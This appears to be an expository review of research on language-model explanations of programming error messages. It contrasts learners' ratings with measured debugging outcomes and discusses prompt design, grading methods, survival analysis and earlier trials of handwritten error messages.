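# Language-model explanations of code errors: learners' ratings and measured debugging gains

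## Error messages and the attempt to explain them

A programming error message is the text that a compiler or interpreter prints when it cannot compile or run a program. For most of the history of programming, learners had to work out alone what a message meant, or ask a teacher. Since about 2022, they have also been able to give the faulty program and the message to a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text and code, and get a few paragraphs in plain language about what went wrong. Learners tend to like these explanations, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they help learners fix their programs.

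### How a program fails

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as Python, Java or C. These languages have far stricter grammar than English, and a processor cannot execute the text as written. A compiler translates the whole text in advance into a form that the machine can run, while an interpreter carries out the source code directly. The distinction is loose in practice. Python's interpreter, for instance, checks and translates the whole file before executing it. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) therefore uses "programming error message" for the output of both compilers and interpreters.

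*Errors and exceptions*, a page of course notes from the University of Cape Town, divides programming errors into syntax, runtime and logical errors. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language. The notes compare it to the English sentence "Would you some tea?", which lacks a verb. Python prints an error message and runs none of the program. A runtime error occurs when a grammatically correct program reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, such as a division by zero. A logical error produces no message. The program runs to the end but gives a wrong answer, perhaps because the programmer typed "max" instead of "min". Explanations of error messages therefore cover only some of the errors that learners have to debug.

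The order in which errors appear can confuse a beginner. LaunchCode's *Error Messages are Good*, a lesson for new programmers, works through a short program with a runtime error on line 1 (a name without its quotation marks) and a syntax error on line 2 (a misplaced comma). Python reports the error on line 2 first because it checks the whole file's syntax before running line 1. The learner sees the error on line 1 only after fixing line 2.

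A typical syntax error message has four parts, according to a guide from the University of Nebraska Omaha: the file name, a line number, the type of error, and the offending line of code with a caret (^) under one spot. The line number is the part beginners most easily misread. It marks where the compiler detected a problem, but the fix may belong elsewhere in the file, according to *Debugging*, a textbook chapter from Kansas State University.

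### A missing bracket

鈴木 (2022), in the Japanese programming column *Python Monthly Topics*, gives a two-line example. The first line assigns a list of seven numbers to "nums" but is missing the closing square bracket. The second line finds the smallest number in the list.

```
nums = [1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 8, 10
min(nums)
```

Python 3.9 prints this:

```
  File "example.py", line 2
    min(nums)
    ^
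SyntaxError: invalid syntax
```

Nothing is wrong with line 2. A beginner who trusts the message will start editing it anyway.

To fix the code from this message, the learner has to know several facts that the message leaves out. The caret marks where Python stopped analysing the text, so the fault may lie earlier. A Python list can run over many lines, so the list is still open at the end of line 1, and Python treats "min" as if it came straight after the 10. A comma or a closing bracket can follow a number at that point, but a new name cannot.

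Even then the learner has to choose between the comma and the bracket. Adding a comma after the 10 is a reasonable guess, but it makes line 2 the eighth item of a list that still has no end. Python 3.9 then reaches the end of the file and prints a different message, about an "unexpected EOF" (end of file). Only someone who knows what the program was meant to do can tell that the list should stop at 10.

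Python's developers have since fixed this message. Version 3.10, released in October 2021, points to line 1 and prints "'[' was never closed". *What's New In Python 3.10* describes many similar changes, including suggestions for misspelt names. The standard message, which experiments use unmodified as their control condition, therefore depends on the Python version, and an explanation that improves greatly on an old message may add little to a new one.

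The newer messages still mislead sometimes. PyCoder's Weekly, a newsletter, featured an example in which three successive commands were missing their closing parentheses, and Python 3.10, 3.11 and 3.12 all printed "Perhaps you forgot a comma?" A learner who followed that message would make the same mistake as in the two-line program.

### The faults of standard messages

Teachers and researchers have complained about error messages since at least 1965. The main survey of the subject is *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful* (2019), by Brett Becker and eleven co-authors. It drew on 330 papers published between 1965 and 2019, according to a talk by Becker recorded in the research seminar report *The Human Factors Impact of Programming Error Messages* (Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2022). Moraru and colleagues take four recurring weaknesses from the survey: too much jargon, poor localization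 of the fault, too little context and too little guidance on what to do next.

Jargon is the easiest problem to see. Before version 3.10, a Python programmer who forgot a closing quotation mark got the message "EOL while scanning string literal". Daniel Zingaro, who wrote a Python textbook, points out that a new learner has no way of knowing that EOL stands for "end of line" or what "scanning" refers to. Participants in the 2022 seminar also thought that words such as "illegal" and "fatal" may frighten novices, though experts can shrug them off.

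The missing bracket shows that a reported location can be misleading, and better engineering cannot remove every such case. In a talk that Becker and colleagues summarise, the computer scientist Tobias Kohn argued that a substantial share of errors have no single location. For example, if a program spells a variable's name one way when creating it and another way when using it, either spelling could be the mistake. Kohn proposed presenting such errors as inconsistencies between two places in the code, which would also give the learner more information about why the program fails.

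One mistake can also produce several error messages. Harvard's *Common Java Errors*, a help page for a programming course, shows a short Java program that lacks one closing brace. An older Java compiler prints five errors for it. Two are for an "illegal start of expression", two are for a missing semicolon, and the last is for reaching the end of the file too soon. None of the messages mentions a brace, but adding it clears all five errors. A learner who tries to fix each error in turn will add semicolons that the program does not need.

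Finally, many messages don't explain how to fix the error. In Python, an "elif" block, which tests a further condition, must come before the "else" block. Real Python's *Python 3.14 Preview* shows that Python 3.13 marks a misplaced "elif" with a caret and the words "invalid syntax". The caret is in the right place, but the message gives no hint of which rule the code broke.

Learners struggle with error messages partly because the messages are written for other readers. Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues (2022) observe in *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* that standard messages typically address people who can already program, or even other software that uses the information to highlight code. But professionals struggle too. In *How Should Compilers Explain Problems to Developers?*, Barik, Murphy-Hill and Parnin asked 68 professional developers to compare messages.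 The developers preferred a message with a well-structured argument when neither message offered a solution, but they accepted a badly argued message if it contained one. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show which message would have led to more repairs.

The 2019 survey ends with a set of guidelines. *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful* (Wilson, 2021), a review of the survey, condenses them into ten headings, which include making messages more readable, reducing the mental effort they demand, giving context, keeping a positive tone, and showing solutions or hints. The survey sorts the guidelines by whether the evidence behind them is historical, anecdotal or empirical, and some of the advice rests on experience and plausibility rather than experiments.

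### What language models changed

Before language models, researchers improved error messages by hand. They intercepted the compiler's output and replaced it with their own wording, one message and one programming language at a time. The labour limited how many messages and languages they could cover, and trials of the rewritten messages gave weak or mixed results. Researchers also had to write each fixed replacement without knowing which program it would appear beside.

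An LLM explanation is text that a large language model writes about an error, usually from the code and the standard message. It removes both limits. Leinonen and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt when they gave OpenAI's Codex model short Python programs with their error messages and asked for a "plain English explanation" of the cause and the fix. The same request works for any program in any common language. For *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) collected explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4 in January 2024, and each full response took between 16 and 30 seconds.

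One of their programs shows how much longer GPT-4's explanations can be than standard error messages. A line of C code tries to define the constant pi with "#const", a command that does not exist. The standard message is a single line identifying "#const" as an invalid preprocessing directive. GPT-4 wrote two paragraphs on what such directives are and the two proper ways to define a constant, then gave the entire corrected program and a closing remark on the change.

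An LLM explanation appears to follow much of the survey's advice. It is readable, refers to the learner's own code, has a patient tone and contains a solution. If the guidelines are right about what learners need, LLM explanations should speed up repairs, so experiments on them also test the older advice. But Leinonen and colleagues found that Codex's wrong explanations sounded as confident as its correct ones, which is especially dangerous for readers who cannot yet tell them apart.

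### Three things an explanation could improve

"Does it help?" can mean at least three things here, and a good answer to one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Learners may find an explanation clearer than the standard error message, less tiring to read or less intimidating. Researchers measure this with ratings, which are participants' own judgements of a message. The benefit is real even if nothing else changes, because poor messages frustrate learners and can undermine their confidence, and some discouraged beginners may give up programming.

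An explanation may also help the learner fix the current error. Researchers measure this through debugging outcomes: whether the learner fixed the program, how long it took, and how many attempts it needed. These outcomes can differ from what learners report. In experiments by Santos and Becker and by Moraru and colleagues, participants rated LLM explanations above standard messages but showed no reliable overall gain in debugging, although some trials in live courses did find gains.

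A programming course is meant to make learners better at debugging later, without assistance. A learner who understands why a bracket was missing should find the next missing one sooner, even if the error message is bad. To measure this improvement, researchers also have to test learners with the explanations switched off.

These benefits can conflict. GPT-4's answer to the "#const" error contains a complete corrected program, which a student can copy without reading the explanation. The student then fixes the error quickly and is probably pleased, but may learn nothing they can use the next week. A hint, which points towards a repair without giving the corrected code, may take the student several more minutes and cause some irritation, but could still help them in the exam.

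Instructors report spending considerable time helping novices with cryptic error messages, according to Leinonen and colleagues. An explanation that students enjoy but cannot act on will not reduce that time, and an end-of-term satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem. Toolmakers are also tempted to rely on ratings, because a thumbs-up button is easy to add and its clicks are easy to count, whereas following a learner's code from the error to a correct repair takes more work. A company that chooses between two styles of message by their ratings may pick the one that helps learners fix fewer errors.

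Whether learners' ratings match their debugging gains also matters to developers of language models, who train their models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If learners favour explanations that do not help them debug, training on those judgements will produce more such explanations, and ratings will rise as a result.

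## How language models explain an error and how experts grade the result

A language model explains an error in response to a prompt, which is the text it is given. The prompt usually contains the faulty program, the standard error message and a request for an explanation. Changing the prompt can turn a vague explanation into an exact one, so an expert's grade applies to the model and prompt together.

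### From a failed program to an explanation

Taylor, Renzella and colleagues (2023), in *dcc --help*, added language-model explanations to DCC, a C compiler for beginners at the University of New South Wales. DCC already printed human-written messages for common novice errors. When a program fails, the student can now type "dcc --help". The tool collects the source code, the compiler's message and the line number, and for a runtime error it adds the values of the program's variables when it stopped. It sends these to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with instructions to act as a tutor and not to fix the program or provide code. The answer appears in the student's terminal under a warning that it may be wrong. In ten weeks students requested about 64,000 explanations, at a total cost of $104.

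In one example, a C program creates a list of ten numbers, fills it with a loop and prints the first number. The loop starts at position 1, but positions in C start at 0, so the first number never gets a value. GPT-3.5 correctly explained that the program was reading a value that had not been set. It then advised adding "numbers[0] = 0;" before the print statement. This works, but it leaves the loop unchanged, and the prompt had ruled out giving code. A human tutor would probably have asked the student where the loop starts.

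The source code is the most important input. Java prints "cannot find symbol" for any name it does not recognise, and a model given only that message can do little more than list common causes. Given the code as well, it can point to the line where the student typed "System.ouch" instead of "System.out". In a study by Santos, Prasad and Becker (2023), adding the code raised the share of perfect fixes from 11% to 79%, according to a summary by Salmon, Hammer and colleagues (2025). Up to 99% of the explanations and up to 83% of the fixes were correct.

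Salmon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the code without the error message. They compared several approaches, including showing it one worked example and training it further on sample explanations. It gave between 2.43 and 3.29 useful responses for each misleading one, or roughly 71% to 77% useful. In *Addressing Compiler Errors*, Widjojo and Treude (2023) had earlier found a similar rate when GPT-3.5 saw only the message, with useful answers for 72 to 75 of 100 Java errors. That rose to 87 to 90 when it saw both the message and the code. The two studies used different programs and graders, so the comparison is rough, but a terse error message seems to help even when the model can read the program.

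The right repair can depend on what the program is for, as it did with the missing bracket, but the model can't always get that from the code and the error message. Some tutoring systems therefore add the assignment text to the prompt. *Software Engineering Educational Experience in Building an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2023) describes a prompt with the assignment, the student's program and several sample corrections from a separate repair tool. The corrections show where the fault is, so the model only has to explain it without giving away the answer.

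More material does not always improve an explanation, though. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested 93 combinations of material on twelve bugs from professional software. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the code to a two-part prompt raised the explanation's score by about 1.2 points out of six, and adding the failing test raised it by about 1.0. Adding the docstring, a short written description of what the code should do, lowered the score by around half a point. This slightly weakens the case for including assignment text, which is the same kind of description. A failing test conveys the intention more exactly, because it states an input and the expected output.

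### Randomness, wording and withheld code

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text from many candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely candidate, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. In the first test of model-written error explanations, Leinonen and colleagues ran the Codex model at 0 and at 0.7, which was then the default. About 67% of the explanations were correct at 0, but only 39% at 0.7.

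The wording of the request mattered too. Leinonen and colleagues tried five phrasings and chose the one that produced the fewest empty answers, 4 out of 81, compared with 27 for the worst. Newer models are less sensitive to wording. Widjojo and Treude asked GPT-4 both "What does the error mean?" and "How can I fix the error?", and it gave a useful answer every time when the prompt included the code.

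Making models withhold the corrected code has been harder. For the missing bracket, a full solution would show the line with the bracket in place, while a hint might mention that every opening bracket needs a closing one and suggest checking line 1. Taylor and colleagues asked for hints twice in the same prompt, yet nearly half of the answers contained code that reviewers considered too much help. The researchers suggested deleting code blocks automatically, but this would not remove a fix written out in prose.

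*Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models* proposes several levels of feedback for the same faulty program, so that a teacher can choose a level or the student can get more detail when a vaguer hint fails. Other researchers have varied the style of the explanation. Moraru and colleagues, for example, used a concise "pragmatic" prompt and a more supportive "contingent" one.

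### Grading by hand

Leinonen and colleagues had two experienced programming teachers answer seven yes-or-no questions about each of 81 Codex outputs. The questions included whether the output was comprehensible, explained the error correctly, gave a correct fix, and improved on the standard message for a novice. The graders found 88% of the outputs comprehensible, but only 48% contained a correct explanation and 33% a correct fix. For "unexpected EOF while parsing", which Python printed when the code ended too early, 11% of the explanations were correct. Codex often suggested changing the indentation when the problem was missing code.

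The graders judged 54% of the outputs an improvement on the standard message, which is more than the share with a correct explanation. The gap was wider for the message about a missing quotation mark, where they judged 50% an improvement and 22% correct. One grader sometimes counted a faulty explanation as an improvement if it pointed the student in the right direction.

Widjojo and Treude graded an answer "instrumental" if it identified the exact cause and gave a clear fix, "helpful" if it gave general assistance, and "misleading" if it left the programmer confused or without a clear direction. Given both the code and the error message, GPT-4 gave instrumental or helpful answers for all 100 errors. A list of possible causes that the programmer still had to sort through could count as helpful, so the perfect score doesn't mean that GPT-4 always identified the exact cause. One of GPT-4's corrected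 programs compiled but crashed when it ran. Another answer in the study had the right fix but a misleading explanation, so a student who copied the code would have repaired the program but learned something false.

Those programs were short, and Leinonen and colleagues had written theirs for their study. Taylor and colleagues instead sampled errors that students had made during their courses. Four reviewers graded 200 explanations of compile-time errors and 200 of runtime errors.

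| Reviewers' judgement | Compile-time errors | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptually accurate | 90% | 75% |
| Free of inaccuracies | 78% | 53% |
| Guidance would solve the problem | 93% | 66% |
| Relevant to the error | 92% | 75% |
| Complete | 72% | 39% |
| Contains a solution in code | 48% | 49% |
| As good as a tutor's explanation | 72% | 45% |

The explanations of runtime errors were worse than those of compile-time errors on every measure of quality. Taylor and colleagues think this is because the model has to work out what the program was doing when it failed, as well as what the code looks like. Of the compile-time explanations, 93% gave workable guidance but only 78% were free of inaccuracies, so some could lead to a repair and still be partly wrong. Agreement between the reviewers ranged from 0.43 to 0.73 depending on the question, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement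 than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Newer models and human assistants

Models newer than Codex and GPT-3.5 have received much better grades. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from six models from 2023 and 2024 on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts judged 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid, and 95.4% of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 3. The measure penalises false comments but not missing ones, so a model that found one mistake out of three could still score 100%. It also counts suggestions about style and other inessential remarks as valid. About 84% of Claude Opus 3's comments identified a problem in the program or suggested a fix.

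Teachers in *Partnering with AI* (2025) graded 55 of 60 pieces of model feedback correct and the other five partly correct. They agreed much less about whether the feedback was good teaching. For example, one teacher liked a hint that revealed a missing calculation, and another did not.

As correctness has improved, length has become a more visible problem. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on finding faults in novice programs. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate, but some models produced so much reasoning that it obscured the fault. In Porbeck and colleagues' study, twelve people with a software background graded explanations by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They accepted its identification of the problem 91% of the time, but found the explanation acceptably brief only 58% of the time. Asking for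 shorter answers may not be enough, since *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) reports that models explained programming concepts too wordily even though the prompt asked them to be concise.

Comparing models with teaching assistants is useful because human explanations have faults too. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises an early comparison by Balse and colleagues. Five undergraduate assistants ranked explanations of 30 programs with logical errors, without knowing who had written each explanation. GPT-3.5 had an average rank of 2.48, almost level with the best assistant's 2.45. Yet half of its explanations contained at least one incorrect statement, and only a third were fully correct. Either the human explanations were also weak, or the assistants missed errors in the explanations they ranked.

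### When models do the grading

Expert grading is slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that marking the feedback from five of their models took 200 hours. Many researchers therefore have a second model grade the first one's explanations, but model graders approve far too many bad ones. In the same study, they typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy can still look high because few comments are invalid, and a grader that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

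This also weakens a more favourable result from Porbeck and colleagues. Their three model judges agreed with the human graders 86% of the time on whether an explanation identified the problem, and 87.5% of the time on whether it gave usable next steps. They conclude that model judges are a reliable substitute on such questions. But the humans passed 91% and 90% of the explanations, respectively, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often than the models did. The finding that tests help and docstrings hurt rests partly on these judges' scores, so human graders need to check it.

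*ExplainRoute* (2026) reports a more informative comparison because it uses scores instead of pass or fail. Three teaching assistants and a model judge scored 200 responses for an introductory Java course, and their scores had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is enough agreement to identify a clearly bad style of response, but not to choose between two good styles.

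### What teachers look for

For the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How useful do teachers find error message explanations generated by AI?*, a researcher interviewed eight experienced secondary-school computing teachers while they tried a code editor. The editor sent the error and the code to GPT-3.5 and asked it to explain the error as a teacher would to a 12-year-old. The teachers found most of the explanations sensible, but each saw at least one that contained something false. The explanations always included a possible code solution, although the prompt had not asked for one.

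The teachers preferred explanations that guided the student. They wanted the editor to remove the solution or show it later, and to use keywords from their own lessons. Most talked about flagging false explanations, or using them in class as examples of what to check, rather than insisting on eliminating them.

The researcher sorted the teachers' comments into 15 themes and compared them with the design guidelines from the 2019 survey of error messages. Ten matched well, mostly those about the content, presentation and validity of an explanation. The themes about teaching and learning matched less well. An expert rubric that covers only the text will miss some of what these teachers cared about, such as whether the student can judge the advice and act on it.

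### From a good grade to a corrected program

A high grade means that someone who understands the error finds the explanation correct, relevant and complete, but not necessarily that a novice can use it. Expert graders already know what is wrong with the program or can work it out, and Porbeck and colleagues gave theirs a description of the cause. A novice has to understand the terms, find the right line and decide whether to believe the explanation. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their tool helped students understand and solve errors. Santos and Becker later tested whether GPT-4's messages helped students in Dublin in practice.

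Porbeck and colleagues came closer to a practical test by giving the explanations to a model and asking it to repair the code. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and three-part prompts, 89% of repairs succeeded after the best-scoring quarter of explanations and 34% after the worst-scoring quarter, compared with 50% without any explanation. A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none, although easier bugs could also have led to both better explanations and more successful repairs. The results also may not apply to beginners, who get confused by jargon and tired of reading in ways a model does not.

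*Evaluating LLM-Generated Feedback for Debugging Assistance in CS1* (2026) compared expert ratings of feedback with how much the feedback helped students identify bugs. For each of seven programs with subtle logical errors, 22 teaching assistants rated five pieces of feedback from GPT-4 models and two from experienced assistants. A model's feedback ranked first or second for five of the seven programs. The researchers then gave the highest-rated feedback to 80 students and measured how well they could identify the bugs before and after reading it. Both kinds of feedback helped, but the human feedback improved the students' accuracy 2.5 times as much.

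Seven programs are too few to settle the matter, and the students had to identify the bugs, not fix them. But the researchers noticed that the models' feedback sometimes listed nonexistent bugs alongside the real ones, which could explain part of the difference. A teaching assistant can recognise a false alarm and ignore it, but a beginner may spend ten minutes trying to fix a correct line.

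## How ratings and debugging performance are measured

A beginner may rate an explanation as clear even after spending ten minutes on a line of code that was already correct. Researchers can notice this only if they collect ratings and also record the learner's attempt to fix the code. Both involve more choices than they seem to. Before language models, trials of rewritten error messages reached opposite conclusions, partly because they counted different things.

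### What the questionnaires ask

Studies usually collect ratings on a five-point scale. Typically, a participant reads a statement about the message and picks a number between "disagree" and "agree". Santos and Becker used four such items and a fifth about length. Moraru and colleagues used eight items, which participants answered after trying to repair a program.

Four of the eight ratings cover readability. Participants judged whether the message used more words than needed, how much jargon it contained, how clear its sentence structure was and how complex its vocabulary was. *On Designing Programming Error Messages for Novices* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2021) reports three related experiments, which found that these same four factors affect readability. A readable message can still be useless, for example "invalid syntax".

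Three more items cover cognitive load, or mental effort, which theorists divide into three types. For intrinsic load, the task's own difficulty, participants said whether the message was "inherently difficult to understand". For extraneous load, which comes from the way the material is presented, they said whether the message's wording or formatting wasted mental effort. For germane load, the effort that goes into understanding, they said whether the message helped them recognise the concept behind the error. Agreement is a bad sign on the first two items and a good sign on the third.

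The item on intrinsic load fits the theory poorly. Two people repairing the same bug face the same intrinsic load, whichever message they read. But participants rated the message itself on this item, and they gave LLM explanations lower scores than standard messages. The item probably measures how hard the message felt to read. The item on germane load comes closest to measuring learning, but it records participants' belief that they understood the concept, which may be mistaken.

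The eighth item is about how respectful the tone is. Moraru and colleagues report the answers under the heading "authoritativeness", a slightly different quality, since a message can be blunt and commanding without being rude.

On some rating scales, the best score is in the middle. Pettit, Homer and Gee (2017), in *Do Enhanced Compiler Error Messages Help Students?*, asked students to rate messages from 1 ("too simple") to 5 ("too detailed"), so the ideal was 3. The average was 3.14. Nobody chose 1 or 5, which makes it less likely that the average came from a class split between students who wanted more detail and students who wanted less.

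Rating scales also limit the analysis. The step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5, so Moraru and colleagues compared the rank order of the answers instead of their averages. Each of their participants saw only one message, so nobody compared an LLM explanation with the standard message for the same program. The timing of the rating also matters, because someone who has just fixed a bug may rate the message more favorably than someone who has just failed.

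### What the logs record

Debugging outcomes come from logs of what participants submitted and when, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the message, though they can still be misleading.

| Outcome | What researchers count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-fix | Time from the start of the task to the first correct repair | Usually leaves out everyone who failed |
| Fix rate | Share of participants or attempts that end in a correct repair | Hardly moves if almost everyone succeeds |
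| Success within k attempts | Share of participants with a correct repair by attempt k | Gives a lucky guess the same credit as a reasoned repair |
| Number of attempts | Submissions before the participant succeeds or stops | Falls when people give up early |
| Repeated error | Same error in the learner's next submission | A new message can hide an old mistake |
| Skipped task | Tasks that participants abandon | Boredom and confusion look the same |
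| Wheel spinning | Many failed submissions without a solution | Depends on where researchers set the threshold |

*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 257 first-semester students, counted a student as "wheel spinning" if they made seven or more submissions on a task without solving it. Seven was the average number of submissions in the trial's data plus one standard deviation, so the same behaviour might not count in a course with harder tasks. A student who gives up after six submissions isn't counted either, so a message that discouraged students could reduce measured wheel spinning by making them give up sooner.

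Repeated errors are an imperfect measure of whether a learner understood a message, because the log records only the messages themselves. If a learner adds a comma to a program with a missing bracket and gets a different message, the log shows no repeated error, although the bracket is still missing. A learner may also correct one mistake and run into another that produces the same message, such as "cannot find symbol", and the log then shows a repeated error.

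Fix rates depend on what counts as a fix. If the program only had to compile, a participant could often succeed by deleting the faulty line. Moraru and colleagues therefore also ran hidden tests on each submission to check whether the program did what it was meant to do. They allowed three attempts and restored the original code after each failure. Most participants either succeeded on the first attempt or never did, so counting successes on later attempts added little.

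Task difficulty matters just as much. Participants in Santos and Becker's experiment fixed 98% of the programs, so even a perfect message could have raised the fix rate by only two percentage points. Harder programs leave more room for improvement, but a fix rate needs many participants because each one contributes only a yes or a no. If an explanation really raised the fix rate from 60% to 75%, a trial with 35 people per group, roughly the size of Moraru and colleagues' groups, would fail to find a statistically significant difference about three times in four. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which researchers write as a p-value below 0.05.

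### Starting and stopping the clock

Studies can use similar names for times that cover different parts of the work. Moraru and colleagues measured time from the start of the task. Zhou and colleagues measured it from a student's first submission to the last, so a student who thought for ten minutes and then submitted a correct program on the first try would have a recorded time of zero.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count the wait for the model's answer. Santos and Becker left out GPT-4's response time. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the recorded wait, or 20 seconds if they had no record. Excluding the wait is reasonable for judging the text of an explanation, especially as models get faster. But a student who waits 20 seconds for an explanation that saves 15 has lost time. Subtracting the wait also assumes that the student did nothing useful during it. Zhou and colleagues'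 students already had the standard message, and some may have used the wait to find the error themselves.

Repair times are also heavily skewed. Most people fix a short program within a few minutes, but a few take much longer. Moraru and colleagues' participants who succeeded with standard messages took 416 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 378. A single interrupted participant can noticeably shift a group's average.

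Santos and Becker took the logarithm of each repair time and reported medians, which reduces the influence of a few very slow repairs. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty, so the comparison is between ratios, such as "20% faster". These methods suit a question about the typical repair. A teacher with a queue of stuck students may care more about total minutes, many of which come from slow repairs.

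### When a rescue looks like a delay

Time-to-fix usually covers only the people who succeed, a more serious problem that neither logarithms nor medians solve. An explanation that helps slow learners succeed also adds their long times to the average.

In an invented trial, two equally able groups of ten learners have 20 minutes to fix a program. With the standard error message, six learners fix it after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 minutes, and the other four never do. With an LLM explanation, the six matching learners each finish a minute sooner, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 minutes. Three of the remaining four, whose counterparts in the first group failed, also fix the program, after 12, 14 and 16 minutes.

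| Measure | Standard message | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | 60% | 90% |
| Mean time, successes only | 4.0 min | 6.7 min |
| Median time, successes only | 3.5 min | 4.0 min |
| Average on a logarithmic scale, successes only | 3.7 min | 4.5 min |
| Still unfixed after 4 minutes | 60% | 50% |
| Still unfixed after 10 minutes | 40% | 40% |
| Still unfixed after 20 minutes | 40% | 10% |
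| Time until half the group had a fix | 5 min | 4 min |
| Mean time with a broken program, up to the limit | 10.4 min | 8.0 min |

Nobody was slower with the explanation and three more people fixed the error, but the mean time-to-fix rose by two-thirds. A researcher who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that the explanation slowed learners down.

The last five rows use everyone's data and come from survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If a learner has not fixed the program after 20 minutes, the researcher has no time-to-fix for them but knows it would have been more than 20 minutes, and survival analysis includes that information.

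The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard calculation, tracks the share of learners whose programs are still broken. Each time someone succeeds, the researcher multiplies the current share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of learners who succeed at that moment and n is the number still working just before it. In the standard-message group, one of ten learners succeeds at 2 minutes, which leaves 90%. Two of the remaining nine succeed at 3 minutes, which leaves 90% × 7/9 = 70%. The share ends at 40%. Plotting the share over time for both groups shows whether an explanation helps early, late or throughout.

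When learners leave early, the calculation normally drops them from n, which assumes that they would have done about as well as those who stayed. That is plausible if a student leaves because the class has ended, but not if the student skips a task because it seems hopeless. Dropping such students would make the message look better than it was, so it is safer to count a skipped task as unfixed up to the time limit. The same applies when participants use up their three attempts.

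The trials discussed here report means, medians or counts instead of survival curves. Moraru and colleagues' results may be an example of the problem. Among their more skilled participants, 90% fixed the program with the longer style of LLM explanation, in an average of 431 seconds, and 68% fixed it with the standard message, in an average of 393 seconds. The longer average could come from people who would have failed with the standard message, from the time needed to read a longer message, or from chance, since each group had only about twenty people and their times varied greatly.

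### Four trials from before language models

Researchers ran into many of these problems when they tested error explanations written by human experts. Four trials in introductory courses show how much the choice of measure can matter.

Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter (2014), in *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual*, randomly divided 83 students at the University of Auckland into two groups. Both wrote short pieces of Java in a web-based tool. One group saw the standard error messages, while the other saw a longer explanation with an example of the same kind of error and its correction. Denny and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the longest run of failed compilations on each exercise, the total number of failed compilations, or the number of compilations needed to clear three common errors.

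The trial was too small to distinguish a large benefit from moderate harm, so the messages may still have had an effect. Students with handwritten messages averaged 67.3 failed compilations and the others 79.6, but the standard deviations were 68.8 and 86.0, about as large as the averages. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect between 46 fewer failures per student and 22 more. Denny and colleagues also suggest that many errors were too easy for a better message to matter. The standard message for a missing semicolon, for example, already told students to insert one.

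Two years later, *An Effective Approach to Enhancing Compiler Error Messages* (Becker, 2016) reported a clear success with Decaf, a Java editor that added handwritten messages for 30 common errors. Becker compared two successive first-year classes of just over 100 students each at a college in Dublin. He counted a repeated error when two compilations in a row produced the same message for the same line. For the 15 most frequent messages, the class with standard messages made 13,849 repeated errors, and the class with Decaf's messages made 9,752, or 30% fewer.

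But the total number of errors for those 15 messages fell by almost the same proportion, from 24,689 to 17,144. Repeated errors therefore made up 56% of the total in the first class and 57% in the second. Students with Decaf's messages made fewer errors but were no less likely to repeat the ones they made, so Becker would have found no improvement if he had measured the share of repeats instead of the number.

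His result also depends on how he compared the two classes. The drop in errors was highly significant when he compared them message by message. When he compared them student by student, he found a significant difference for the 15 most frequent errors but not for all errors together. The comparison by student is more convincing, because a few struggling students can produce a large share of many different messages. The classes were also a year apart, so the second may have had better programmers or people who wrote less code.

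Pettit and colleagues measured how often students repeated an error in their next submission. They added handwritten messages for common errors to Athene, a tool that compiles and marks C++ homework at Abilene Christian University in Texas, and analysed 36,050 submissions from eight semesters. Students repeated the error 13.7% of the time after a standard message alone and 14.0% of the time when a handwritten message was added. The researchers concluded that the handwritten messages brought no measurable benefit.

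Their published counts allow two other comparisons. During the four semesters in which Athene showed handwritten messages for some errors and only standard ones for the rest, students repeated 14.0% of the errors with a handwritten message and 18.8% of the others. The rate was lower for errors with handwritten messages in every semester. But the rate for all errors rose from 11.4% in the four semesters before Athene introduced handwritten messages to 16.4% in the four after. Depending on the comparison, the same data can suggest that the messages helped, had no effect or did harm.

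None of these comparisons is fair. Pettit and colleagues wrote messages for the most common errors, which may also be the easiest to fix, and the classes differed from one semester to the next. The new messages also gave students a reason to submit broken code. Of the 28 students who answered a survey, 17 had submitted a program at least once just to see Athene's message. One of them could not understand the compiler's output on her own computer, so she submitted the broken program to Athene on purpose. Athene's message helped her get past the error, but the log counts that submission as an extra failure.

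The same survey provides an early example of favorable ratings without a clear improvement in results. Of the 28 students, 22 said the handwritten messages helped them see how to fix the problem, and 21 said the messages helped them avoid the same mistakes in other programs. But the overall share of submissions with compile errors did not fall significantly. The 28 volunteers may not represent the hundreds of students whose submissions were logged.

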